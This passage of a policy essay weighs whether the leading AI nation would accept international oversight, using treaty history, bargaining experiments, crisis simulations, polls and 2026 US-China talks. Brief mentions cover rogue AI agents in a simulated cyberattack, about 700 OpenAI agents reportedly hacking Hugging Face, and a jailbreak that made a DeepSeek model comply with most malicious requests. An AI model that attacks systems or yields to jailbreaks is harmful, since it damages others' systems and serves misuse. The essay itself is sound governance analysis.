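The United States was also far ahead in communications satellites in the early 1960s. It put one into an orbit matched to the earth's rotation in 1963, and western Europe did not have a comparable satellite of its own until 1974. In August 1964, the United States invited other countries to co-own the first global system, Intelsat, although an American company could have owned it alone and rented capacity to everyone else.

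One reason was that the leader needed partners. A satellite telephone call requires a ground station at each end, and in most countries the state ran the telephone service and could refuse the connection. Washington also wanted a system that would look more generous than anything the Soviet Union could offer. Waiting would also have been risky, because European governments were already discussing their own satellites.

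The first terms heavily favoured the United States. Its representative, Comsat, a private company that Congress had created for the purpose, held 61 percent of the shares and managed the system. Western European members together held 30.5 percent, and Canada, Australia and Japan shared the other 8.5 percent. Countries that joined later could receive no more than 17 percent in total, and the original members' shares would shrink in proportion. The American share therefore could not fall below 50.6 percent (83 percent of 61).

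Votes followed shares, and Comsat, the largest member, could block any decision. For important decisions it also needed the support of members with at least another 12.5 percent of the votes, which gave the Europeans some influence while Comsat kept control.

The other members accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. The founders had agreed to negotiate permanent terms within a few years. By then, Intelsat had many more members, European engineers knew more about satellites, and resentment of Comsat's role as both largest owner and manager had grown. Under the permanent terms, which took effect in 1973, each member's share depended on its use of the system. No member could cast more than 40 percent of the board's votes, and an international staff gradually took over management. The American share fell to about a quarter by the early 1980s as other countries made more calls.

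The United States was less willing to share its rockets. France and West Germany needed an American rocket to launch their first joint satellite, and Washington agreed only on condition that they did not use the satellite commercially, in competition with Intelsat. The restriction strengthened the French case for a competing European rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979 and later took much of the commercial launch market.

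Intelsat is the most encouraging of these bargains for anyone who wants a leader to share, but its members were mostly American allies and countries that could not have built satellites themselves. The Soviet Union, which had its own communications satellites from 1965, stayed out and founded a rival organisation in 1971. A satellite network also becomes more useful to its owner as others join, whereas sharing military technology reduces the leader's advantage. AI has both commercial and military uses, so Intelsat is a better model for sharing access to AI services than for sharing control of the most advanced systems.

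### What studies of many agreements have found

Theorists disagree about whether equal power helps negotiations. *The Importance of Power Balance in Nuclear Arms Negotiations* defends a revised theory of unequal bargaining using two cases, the Cuban missile crisis and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty set the same limit of zero for both sides, and to reach it the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States. Theorists can read the treaty in different ways partly because its equal terms required unequal sacrifices.

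*Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe* (Lippert, 2025) includes a study, written with Jordan Becker, of 29 European agreements on non-nuclear forces since 1918. The stronger side accepted a cut in its relative power in only seven of them. The other 22 left the balance roughly as it was, whether or not the two sides were equal.

Lippert's theory is that the stronger side gives ground when it is short of resources, thinks the military balance is unstable, and sees the wider world as fairly peaceful. The theory classified 23 of the 29 agreements correctly, but predicting "no change" every time would have got 22 right. It did better at identifying the rare cases in which the stronger side gave ground. This happened in four of the seven agreements where the theory predicted it, and in only three of the other 22. The three conditions were also judged by the people testing the theory,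 from historical accounts that already included the outcome, which may have made the theory look better than it is.

If Lippert is right about resources, the leader's finances matter as well as the size of its lead. In 1921 the United States could afford the naval arms race, but Congress did not want to pay for it. Private companies pay for most American AI development, so investors would have to be reluctant to fund it, or the government would have to be willing to restrain companies that still had money to spend.

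*External Threats, Internal Threats, and State Support for Arms Control* (Risse 2022) measures support for arms control by votes in the UN General Assembly after the Cold War. The main analysis covers 159,423 votes by 169 countries. Weaker states with a major-power rival were less supportive than other weaker states, by about two votes in a hundred. Major powers with a major-power rival showed no significant difference, while those with a weaker rival were more supportive, by six or seven votes in a hundred on Risse's scale.

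Risse (2025) argues in *Interstate rivalry, major power status, and state support for arms control* that major powers can shape agreements so that the limits fall mainly on others. A weaker state therefore expects to lose more from arms control than its powerful rival does, while two major powers can stop each other from tilting the terms. This argument fits the Soviet refusal of 1964 well, although the data begin decades later. But the effect on weaker states is small, and a government gives up much less by voting for a resolution than by accepting a treaty that limits its own weapons.

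### Agreements that nobody tried to make

Lippert studied only agreements that states had concluded, which leaves out important evidence about rivals that never reached one. Suppose there are 20 pairs of rivals at parity and 20 pairs in which one side is far ahead. Ten of the equal pairs negotiate and five reach agreement. Only two of the unequal pairs negotiate, and one reaches agreement. Half of the negotiations succeed in each group, so a historian who studied only negotiations would conclude that a lead makes no difference, even though agreement is five times as common at parity. The bias could also run the other way if unequal rivals often settled matters informally, without a treaty.

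Including failed attempts such as Johnson's freeze offer reduces the selection bias, but these are also a selected group. A government usually makes a formal proposal only if it expects a reply or wants credit for trying. Harding's advisers saw the Washington proposal partly as a way to get such credit, since Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, one of the American delegates, did not believe Britain or Japan would accept it. Nobody can count the proposals that officials dropped because the lead was obviously too large or too small.

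Treaties also often confirm decisions that governments have already made. Costlow argues that the Washington treaty did this, because budgets in all three countries were forcing cuts before the conference met. Katō said there was no chance of building the fleet he had planned and that he wanted an opportunity to scrap it. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued more generally in 1996 that states comply with most treaties because those treaties require little beyond what the members would have done anyway. A long record of compliance may therefore be weak evidence that a leader would obey an authority that asked it to give up something it wanted.

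Risse's voting data partly avoid this problem, because almost every state votes on every resolution whether or not a treaty follows. But they measure what governments say they support, and no comparable data exist on what leaders and followers have privately refused to discuss.

### Followers and third states

In all four bargains, the leader mainly made concessions that were easy for it, such as forgoing bases it was not going to build or sharing technology it could sell. None of the four let the other members stop the strongest one by force or by vote. Japan could leave the naval treaty, the Soviet Union could build more missiles, and Intelsat's members could outvote Comsat on business matters after 1973, but these options did not amount to joint enforcement. Even the IAEA, which has the strongest inspection system of the four, does not apply its main rules to the states with the most weapons.

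A large lead prevented agreement in the missile race until the Soviet Union had nearly caught up, but states agreed to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and Intelsat despite much wider gaps. The most likely reason is that most of the lower-ranked members of those two were third states, which did not expect to compete with the leader and could gain from its technology or from restraint by their neighbours. A state that still hopes to catch up has more to lose from a fixed rank. India's refusal to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty fits this explanation, because India wanted to keep the option of becoming a nuclear power.

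The precedents also give conflicting evidence on whether an agreement should fix members' rank or let it change. The Washington Naval Treaty's fixed ratio lasted 14 years, while the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 1967 cutoff for nuclear-weapon states still holds. Intelsat's shares changed with each member's use of the system, which let the organisation adjust as the American lead shrank. An AI authority could similarly tie votes to each member's share of the world's computing power, but members would then gain influence by installing more chips, which the authority might be trying to limit.

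China is close behind the United States in AI models, as the Soviet Union was in missiles in 1969, and might accept equal limits. It is far behind in chips, as Japan was in shipbuilding in 1921, and might want to stop a race that it expects to lose. The Japanese case supports Anthropic's view that a large lead makes the follower willing to negotiate. But the United States got Japan's agreement by scrapping ships it was already building, accepting equality with Britain, and agreeing not to build new defences on its western Pacific islands. China would probably ask for similar concessions, such as limits on American data centres or looser export controls.

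## Experiments, simulated crises and opinion surveys

In experiments with volunteers, researchers can change one condition, such as the size of one side's lead, and keep the others the same. They can't do this with historical cases, for example by rerunning the Washington naval conference with a smaller American lead to see whether Japan would still have signed. The volunteers are usually students or online workers playing for small sums, so their choices are better evidence of how people reason when they are ahead or behind than of what a government would sign.

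### Games in which unequal players share a danger

In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (2011), Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues divided 240 students in Germany into groups of six. Each player started with €40 and paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, the group had a 50 percent chance of losing all its remaining money.

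A computer chose the payments for the first three rounds. In half of the groups it took €2 a round from everyone. In the other half it took €4 a round from three "poor" players and nothing from three "rich" ones, so the poor entered the fourth round with €28 and the rich with €40. Every group then had €36 in its fund and needed €84 more. In some groups, players could also make non-binding pledges after the third and seventh rounds about how much they planned to pay.

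| | Without pledges | With pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal players | 5 of 10 groups reached the target | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal players | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

With only ten groups in each condition, the effect of inequality is uncertain. If inequality made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least as wide as 5 to 2 in this direction about 17 percent of the time. The evidence for pledges is somewhat stronger. In total, 13 of the 20 groups that could make pledges succeeded, compared with 7 of the 20 that could not, and chance would produce a gap at least that wide in that direction about 6 percent of the time.

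Poor players had little to gain from sharing the remaining cost equally. If nobody made any further payments, a poor player had an even chance of keeping €28, or €14 on average. If all six paid €2 in each of the seven remaining rounds, the poor player would also keep €14. The same payments would leave a rich player with €26, compared with an average of €20 if nobody paid. The rich could therefore afford to pay more. If they paid €20 each and the poor paid only €8 each, everyone would finish with €20.

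The successful unequal groups did roughly this, and by the end their rich and poor members had each paid about €20, counting the computer's payments. In the unequal groups that failed, the rich had paid an average of €12.83 and the poor €18.17. The difference began in the first free round, when rich players paid an average of €3.17 in groups that later succeeded and €2.06 in groups that failed. The extra payments from three rich players came to about €3 of the €84 still needed, so they probably mattered more as a signal than as money. Players also judged fairness in their own favour, with 90 percent of the poor but only 62 percent of the rich agreeing afterwards that the rich should have paid more.

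A leader in AI resembles the rich students in this game because it has more to give up. But the rich students had the most to lose if their group failed, while a state with a large lead might do well without an agreement. Equal terms gave the poor students nothing, and the rich had to compensate them, whereas in the bargaining example the follower had to compensate the leader for accepting equal terms. Which case is closer to AI depends on whether governments are more concerned about a common danger or about a prize that only one of them can win.

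The game also made promises unusually easy to check, because players learned after every round what each of the others had paid. Most players kept their pledges, but they might not have if violations had taken months to discover, as in Gan's model.

Wang, Hilbe and Zhang extended this work in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* (2026), which reports experiments with more than 1,600 students in Beijing. In one set of games, two or four players who could not communicate received an income every round and earned a bonus if their combined payments reached a target. Groups with unequal incomes reached the target less often than groups with equal incomes, even when the richer players' money counted for more.

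Wang and colleagues suggest that unequal players had different ideas of what was fair. Suppose one player has 36 points, the other has 12, and they must pay in a total of 24 to earn a bonus of 20 each. If they pay 12 each, they finish with 44 and 20. If each pays half their points, they finish with 38 and 26. Both do better under either rule than if they pay nothing, but the richer player prefers the first rule and the poorer player the second. Unequal pairs failed most often in the early rounds and then improved, while unequal groups of four had low success rates throughout. Two governments negotiating over AI might not get enough attempts to learn from their failures.

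The United States and China could have the same disagreement about chips. Suppose the United States has seven times as much computing power as China, and each side agrees to switch off a number of chips equal to half of China's stock. The ratio would rise from 7:1 to 13:1. If each side switched off half of its own stock, the ratio would stay at 7:1, but the United States would give up seven times as many chips as China.

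Poorer players may also bear more than their share of the burden. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* links unequal resources to an unfair division of the work. The poor still have a reason to contribute, because a catastrophe would put them at as much risk as anyone else. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* also reports disproportionate payments by the poor, in groups where two players started with £20 and two with £10. The experiment varied whether players owed their money to merit, luck or an unknown cause, but not the size of the gap. The experiments by Tavoni and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues also used only one size of gap each, so none of the three can show whether a large lead is worse for cooperation than a small one.

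### A race between two companies

The players in those games could not overtake one another. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) added a race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, pairing 338 people recruited online as rival companies. In each round, a company chose either Safe development, which moved it forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted nine rounds on average. The company in front at the end won 100 points, but could then suffer a setback that wiped out everything it had earned. The risk of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

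In a nine-round race, a company that always chose Unsafe against a rival that always chose Safe would earn an average of 109 points at a maximum risk of 10 percent, 49 at 60 percent and 12 at 90 percent. Two companies that always chose Safe would earn 59 points each. Players therefore had much more reason to be careful at 90 percent than at 60 percent, yet they chose Unsafe about equally often. This contradicted the researchers' main preregistered prediction. It is also a reason for caution about models of a pause, such as the one by Roussel and colleagues, in which states hold back once the danger is great enough. Contrary to a second preregistered prediction, players' general willingness to take risks did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

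The players seemed to respond more to each other. If a rival had just chosen Unsafe, a player's odds of doing the same were about 1.8 times as high. When both had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered that player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. Several race models predict this pattern, in which the leader is careful and the follower is reckless.

The evidence for the effect of a lead is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for it only after their registered predictions had failed, and it was statistically significant in just one of their two fullest analyses (p = 0.048 and p = 0.113). Players who had just chosen Unsafe did not become more careful when they were ahead. The rules also encouraged followers to take risks, because a company that cut corners and still lost the race faced no setback. Players could not propose an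 agreement or pay for inspections, so the experiment tests the pressure to race but not ways of relieving it.

### Simulated AI crises

Crisis exercises give players much more freedom, and some of the players are real officials. In the tabletop game Intelligence Rising, teams play the United States, China and AI developers such as Microsoft and Baidu. Its facilitators reported in 2024 that, in 43 games over four years, teams often made international agreements but found it hard to make them robust. Good outcomes nearly always required cooperation between teams that had strong reasons to compete. The size of each lead depended on what the teams had done earlier, so the facilitators could not separate its effect from that of the players' other choices.

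*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran six times. Participants had to recommend a course of action to the American president. They first received intelligence reports that China would spend $200 billion to reach artificial general intelligence within 12 months. Then they learned that a leading American company claimed to have reached it already and wanted government support.

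The players gave opposite advice about the same American lead, depending on which danger they thought was worse. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American development or counter China's, while those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Players who thought the first state to reach artificial general intelligence would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

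Players also had to decide whether to believe the Chinese timetable and the American company's claim. They wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. An authority that tested unreleased models could answer part of that question, but advice in this exercise depended just as much on what players thought a lead was for.

Every run used the same scenario, so the exercise cannot show whether a wider or narrower lead would have changed anyone's mind. China appeared only in the reports that players received, so those who wanted an understanding with it never had to negotiate one, and nobody had to consider the terms from the follower's side.

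The AI Futures Project has run games in which players represent China. One game, which resembled the project's Plan A, included an American government that was unusually worried about AI and led an international agreement to pause. Such a game can test whether an agreement holds together, but it assumes that the leading country is willing to sign. In another game, one AI system had nearly half of the world's computing power during one phase and was far ahead of the rest. Someone involved thought afterwards that China, which was in a difficult position, should have pressed harder for a deal early on. Bargaining theory likewise implies that a follower should press for an early deal when the lead is growing.

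Other exercises have involved more senior players but had less to do with national leads. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), another report in the RAND series, describes ten exercises about a pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus, whose 119 participants included senior government officials. In *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), players responded to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. In both scenarios, the immediate problem was an emergency that could hurt every country, whichever one was ahead in AI.

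Officials from third states have also taken part. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, ran simulated AI crises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. These officials are much closer to the real decision than students are. But the exercises were meant to prepare them for AI risks, and a minister who handles an emergency well may still have no settled view on whether to give an international body power over national companies.

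None of these exercises compared players who began with different leads. American officials may have made that comparison in private. According to *Did America just lose the AI race to China?*, Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, organised a simulation of an AI arms race with China in the White House Situation Room in 2022. It covered trade wars, real wars and the possible arrival of artificial general intelligence, but the results are classified.

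### What people tell pollsters

Public opinion could make it easier or harder for a government to accept an international authority, much as Congress's reluctance to pay for warships helped the naval treaty of 1922. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it. In polling that Roussel and colleagues cite, 64 percent of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until it was shown to be safe and controllable. The institute did this polling itself, and two of Roussel's co-authors are affiliated with it, but a separate Reuters/Ipsos poll supported the result.

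Slowing AI was already popular in 2023. About 60 percent of respondents supported the institute's call for a six-month pause, while 43 percent in a YouGov poll were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. If the two samples are comparable, some people wanted a pause for reasons other than extinction. An authority designed only to prevent extinction might disappoint some of the people who seem to support it. In 2025, 64 percent supported a ban with no fixed end, but this is not evidence that support grew, because a six-month pause is a much smaller demand.

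These answers also do not show that Americans would accept an international body with power over American companies. Someone who supports banning superintelligence until it is safe may assume that the American government will decide when that is. The same person could easily oppose joint enforcement, under which Chinese officials would share in the decision and foreign inspectors might visit American laboratories.

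Support might also depend on what people believe about China. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, opposed the 2025 proposal, arguing that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. People who had just heard this argument might be less willing to support a ban than people who had heard only about the danger. They might also support a ban that applied to both countries while rejecting one that applied only to their own.

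Pollsters could measure how the perceived size of a lead affects support for an international authority. They could describe the same authority to two random halves of a sample, telling one half that China is two months behind and the other that it is nine months behind. Both figures are within the range of current estimates. If support differed between the halves, the perceived lead would be the cause. The same experiment in China could test whether a wider gap makes people more eager for limits or more afraid that limits would keep their country in second place.

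Finke considers public support for limits plausible in the United States and Britain but describes data from most other countries as sparse. The sparse data make the follower's position harder to judge than the leader's. Chinese respondents may also hesitate to criticise a technology their government promotes, and their government can ignore public opinion more easily than an elected one.

Surveys of experts have a different weakness, because an expert's estimate of the risk doesn't show which policy they would support. The large survey that Roussel and colleagues used to estimate the risk of catastrophe asked researchers how dangerous advanced AI might be. A researcher who sees a 10 percent chance of disaster could conclude that both countries should accept inspectors, or that the more careful country should hurry to finish first. The players in RAND's exercise divided in much the same way.

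## What governments and laboratories have said and accepted since 2025

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents. Neither has agreed to let anyone else limit, inspect or stop its AI development. A government may reject every proposal in public while privately deciding what it could accept, so public refusals are weak evidence of its position, and signed agreements are a safer guide than public statements.

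### The United States

The American government has opposed central international control of AI throughout this period. In February 2025 the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, though China, France and India signed it. That September Michael Kratsios, President Donald Trump's science adviser, told the UN that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

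McBride and Thierer (2025), two policy researchers outside the government, argue for this position more fully in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*. They warn that other countries would use any new limits on American AI to catch up or even pull ahead. They also expect authoritarian states to cheat. Monitors could not detect the cheating without deep access to models, data and private code, and the two researchers think it highly unlikely that anyone would grant that access.

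This is a good argument against a treaty that nobody can verify, but a weaker one against verification itself, because the United States would be one of the states refusing access.

American officials have since made two different objections. On September 8, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks with China, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, quotes him in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which argues for immediate talks. Later that month Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A verified Chinese promise to pause would answer Bessent's objection but not Trump's, because a joint pause would also stop the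 United States from extending its lead in capability.

The US government objects more to foreign control of AI than to control in general. The Center for American Progress describes a confidential licensing system for advanced models that the administration built up during 2026. The government used export controls to take two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, off the market for weeks, and OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. Chinese open-weight models were exempt, so for a time the United States, though ahead, restricted its own companies more than China's. With this system, the government could carry out an international agreement more easily, but it would be no more willing to let other states supervise the system.

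### The dialogue and the incident channel

Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping discussed an AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it. Officials held the first session in September as part of their regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on September 20. Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the American side proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Trump and Xi approved the dialogue and the notification system within a week.

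The White House announced that the United States and China would both refer to AI as "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, as Berkowitz noted. However, *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, still called it "artificial intelligence".

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that the channel does not require trust, only an admission that both countries are vulnerable. It would be most useful early in a crisis, when a government under attack by an AI system has to work out whether the other government intended it. The channel would help only if someone answered. In 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. As of November 17, 2026, neither government had said publicly who would staff the new channel or what would follow an alert,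 according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The next round was due in November. Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. It is unclear whether the dialogue met separately that month. The visible results came from Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, Trump said he would not allow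 strong regulation of AI.

Both accounts are American. The military commitment is broader than Xi's November 2024 agreement with President Biden that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons. It is also easy to make, because commanders have their own reasons to want the final say, and an outsider could hardly tell whether an officer had weighed a machine's recommendation or just approved it. Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with competition, which is probably why the two leaders could reach it.

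### China

China's demands suit a country that is second in AI. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for all countries to have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size or strength, and opposed using technological monopolies to cut other countries off. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and Xi spoke at its launch in 2026. The Center for American Progress describes the organization as Beijing's answer to Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains. Most reports of Xi's speech focused on openness, which in practice means the open-weight models that Chinese companies publish. Xi also said that countries should "ensure that AI is always under human control".

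China has presented the organisation as a way to widen access to AI and promote cooperation, rather than as an inspectorate. It would have no more authority than a standards body. It gives other countries a reason to side with China, since American policy is to choose who gets the best chips.

In September a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether the dialogue with Washington was enough to govern AI worldwide. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that the UN should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In 1946 the Soviet Union, which trailed the United States, feared majority votes because the United States could expect to win them. China can expect more support than the Soviet Union could, since over 140 countries co-sponsored its 2024 General Assembly resolution on helping poorer countries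 build up AI. It also has a veto in the Security Council.

A month later Foreign Minister Wang Yi suggested something closer to a two-country partnership, saying that China and the United States should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts...* (2026). Beijing does not yet have to choose between working through the UN, where it would have the support of many countries, and bilateral talks, which would give it equal standing with the United States, the leader in AI.

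Shortly before the September talks, China's state broadcaster published a post that many observers read as a list of Chinese conditions. According to the Center for American Progress, the first was to separate genuine security threats from "merely technological competition". The second was that, before asking China to restrict its models, the United States should investigate its own companies and submit them to third-party audits to show that any rules bind them too. The think tank also mentions a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. If Beijing meant it, the proposal would go well beyond anything the two governments have accepted, because joint testing requires access to each other's models.

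The first condition is harder to meet. An AI system that finds flaws in software is both a security threat and a competitive advantage, so a rule against the threat would also protect whoever was ahead. The think tank argues that the United States has already mostly met the second condition, since state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI and Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. But those are American checks on American companies, and a Chinese official who doubted them would want a say in who does the auditing.

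Lim and Kok report that Beijing has also objected to any measure that would restrict its ability to catch up. Chip controls are the main such measure. It is less clear what Beijing has done in response. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, counts China's export bans on critical minerals and rare earths as retaliation for American controls, but Wu attributes the rare earth restrictions to American tariffs. If tariffs were the cause, the bans show little about how China reacts to being held back in AI.

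Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chip they can buy under licence, because China was trying to build its own supply. Beijing has also discouraged some purchases. More American chips are the obvious thing for the United States to offer China in exchange for an agreement, but they may therefore be worth less to the Chinese government than to Chinese laboratories, which rent as many as they can abroad.

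### Third states and the UN

Countries other than the United States and China have asked for more than either of them has offered. On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) that the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

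American laboratories signed although their government did not. France and Canada may hear of an accident directly from one of these companies, without waiting for Washington. But each company decides what testing is appropriate, and Washington could still stop it from sharing a model or a secret. The six countries also have not threatened to keep out products from companies that refuse to sign, although Trager and his co-authors expected a small group to put pressure on outsiders this way.

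On November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). He cannot require any state to take part. A year is longer than most estimates of how far China is behind in AI models, so China could in principle catch up while countries are still negotiating.

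Many other countries have reason to want oversight of the leading country as well as the one behind it. The Cairo Review describes how the United States drew Japan and the Netherlands into its chip controls against their will, and both have resisted parts of them. It also warns that if laboratories keep their most capable models private, even American allies will no longer be able to judge how close anyone is to artificial general intelligence.

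| Measure | Who has accepted it | What it requires | Place on the ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | United States and China | Warnings about serious incidents, which they have not defined in public | The lowest rung |
| AI dialogue | United States and China | Meetings, and perhaps an exchange of testing methods | Below a standards body, because there is no common standard |
| Humans in major military decisions | United States and China, by Bessent's account | Restraint in how each uses AI | A norm with no authority behind it |
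| "Minimum guardrails" | United States and China, by Trump's account | Nothing specific | None yet |
| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | Alerts, and outside testing "where appropriate" | An incident channel with some voluntary testing |
| UN framework | Nobody yet | Independent oversight, in a form still to be negotiated | Possibly an inspectorate |

None of the accepted measures gives one state a right to check what another is doing.

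### Would a longer lead bring China to the table?

Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, makes the case for widening the American lead first. Anthropic argues that if Chinese models are close behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release products before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of losing ground. In the favourable scenario for 2028, the United States has tightened chip controls and is 12 to 24 months ahead in capability. China does not match a new American model until 2029 or 2030, and democracies use the time to set the rules. More countries then join the stronger side, and the United States gains leverage to win Chinese cooperation on AI governance. In the unfavourable scenario, China is only a few months behind, which leaves no time to spare.

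Part of the case is that Chinese laboratories are less careful. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get round a model's safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures are about misuse and do not show that Chinese laboratories would become more careful if they were further behind. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, players who were behind took more risks, if anything.

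Anthropic says it supports mostly dialogue with Chinese experts about shared dangers, which belongs near the bottom of the ladder. It also hopes that a lead would secure favourable terms for democracies. In bargaining theory, a stronger leader gets a larger share of any deal, but it does not follow that more deals become possible. The lead in the favourable scenario is also still growing, which is when a follower has most reason to doubt the leader's promises. China might respond to American leverage with a larger effort of its own, though Anthropic would presumably answer that China will not have the chips for one.

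An essay in the Cairo Review takes the opposite view. It says that the American controls began as a proposal to prevent anyone from misusing advanced AI, and that officials turned this proposal into a policy of slowing down China. The essay argues that the policy has blocked an international regime that might have reduced the danger, because safety rules without China would not be global. It adds that the policy could cause a war, since Beijing might move against Taiwan if it believed that American companies were close to building artificial general intelligence with chips made there.

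The two sides also disagree about the facts. According to the essay, the companies building China's best models are civilian and have little or no connection to its military. Anthropic says the Chinese military uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Both statements could be true, since a military can download an open-weight model without asking its developer.

The events of autumn 2026 count against the strong form of the essay's argument. On September 8 three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models, but China still agreed to the dialogue and the channel 18 days later. In November Washington tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Xi still met Trump there. Chip controls have not stopped China from talking, but they could still stop it from accepting inspectors or limits, as the state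 broadcaster's first condition suggests. These events don't support Anthropic's position either, because China agreed to talk when its models were months behind, not a year or two.

The Center for American Progress wanted talks immediately, whatever the size of the lead. It argued that the US and Chinese governments need to understand the danger but do not need to trust each other. The Chinese Communist Party would want to prevent a rogue AI system from causing disorder that threatened its rule, and it probably thinks such a system is most likely to come from an American laboratory that is rushing. If so, the follower has a reason to talk that does not depend on catching up, and the leader can easily offer an honest account of its failures. The think tank suggested opening with a technical briefing on an incident in July, when some 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing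 AI models.

The think tank proposed five results for September: an emergency line, a definition of a genuine security threat, a working group on slowing development, a joint declaration that research on controlling AI should be public, and a statement by the two presidents. The governments adopted the emergency line and agreed to keep meeting, but announced no definition and nothing about slowing development. The think tank favored publishing American research on control even if China did not reciprocate, because Chinese developers might build it into models used worldwide. Companies may be less willing to share such research, because a method that makes a model more obedient also makes it a better product.

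### The appeal to pace the frontier

Some of the strongest calls for restraint in 2026 came from inside the leading country's laboratories. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter warning that development could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They urged the American government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", in which AI does much of the work of building its successors. They did not explain how this should be done. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter.

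On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slowdown on safety grounds. He also wrote, as quoted by Lim and Kok, that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the US and the world". In 2017, according to The Cairo Review, Amodei had warned that a race between the two countries could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". These views are compatible, but together they imply that only the leading country can reduce both dangers, by using some of its lead to proceed more cautiously.

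The American lead may be too small for a long slowdown. On the rough estimate given earlier, China would catch up within about a year if the United States halted, and perhaps much sooner. Any longer slowdown needs either Chinese participation or a bigger lead. This connects Amodei's essay with the paper his company published in May, in which chip controls give American laboratories time they could use to be careful. But the same controls give Beijing grounds to see a call for pacing as another way to keep China behind.

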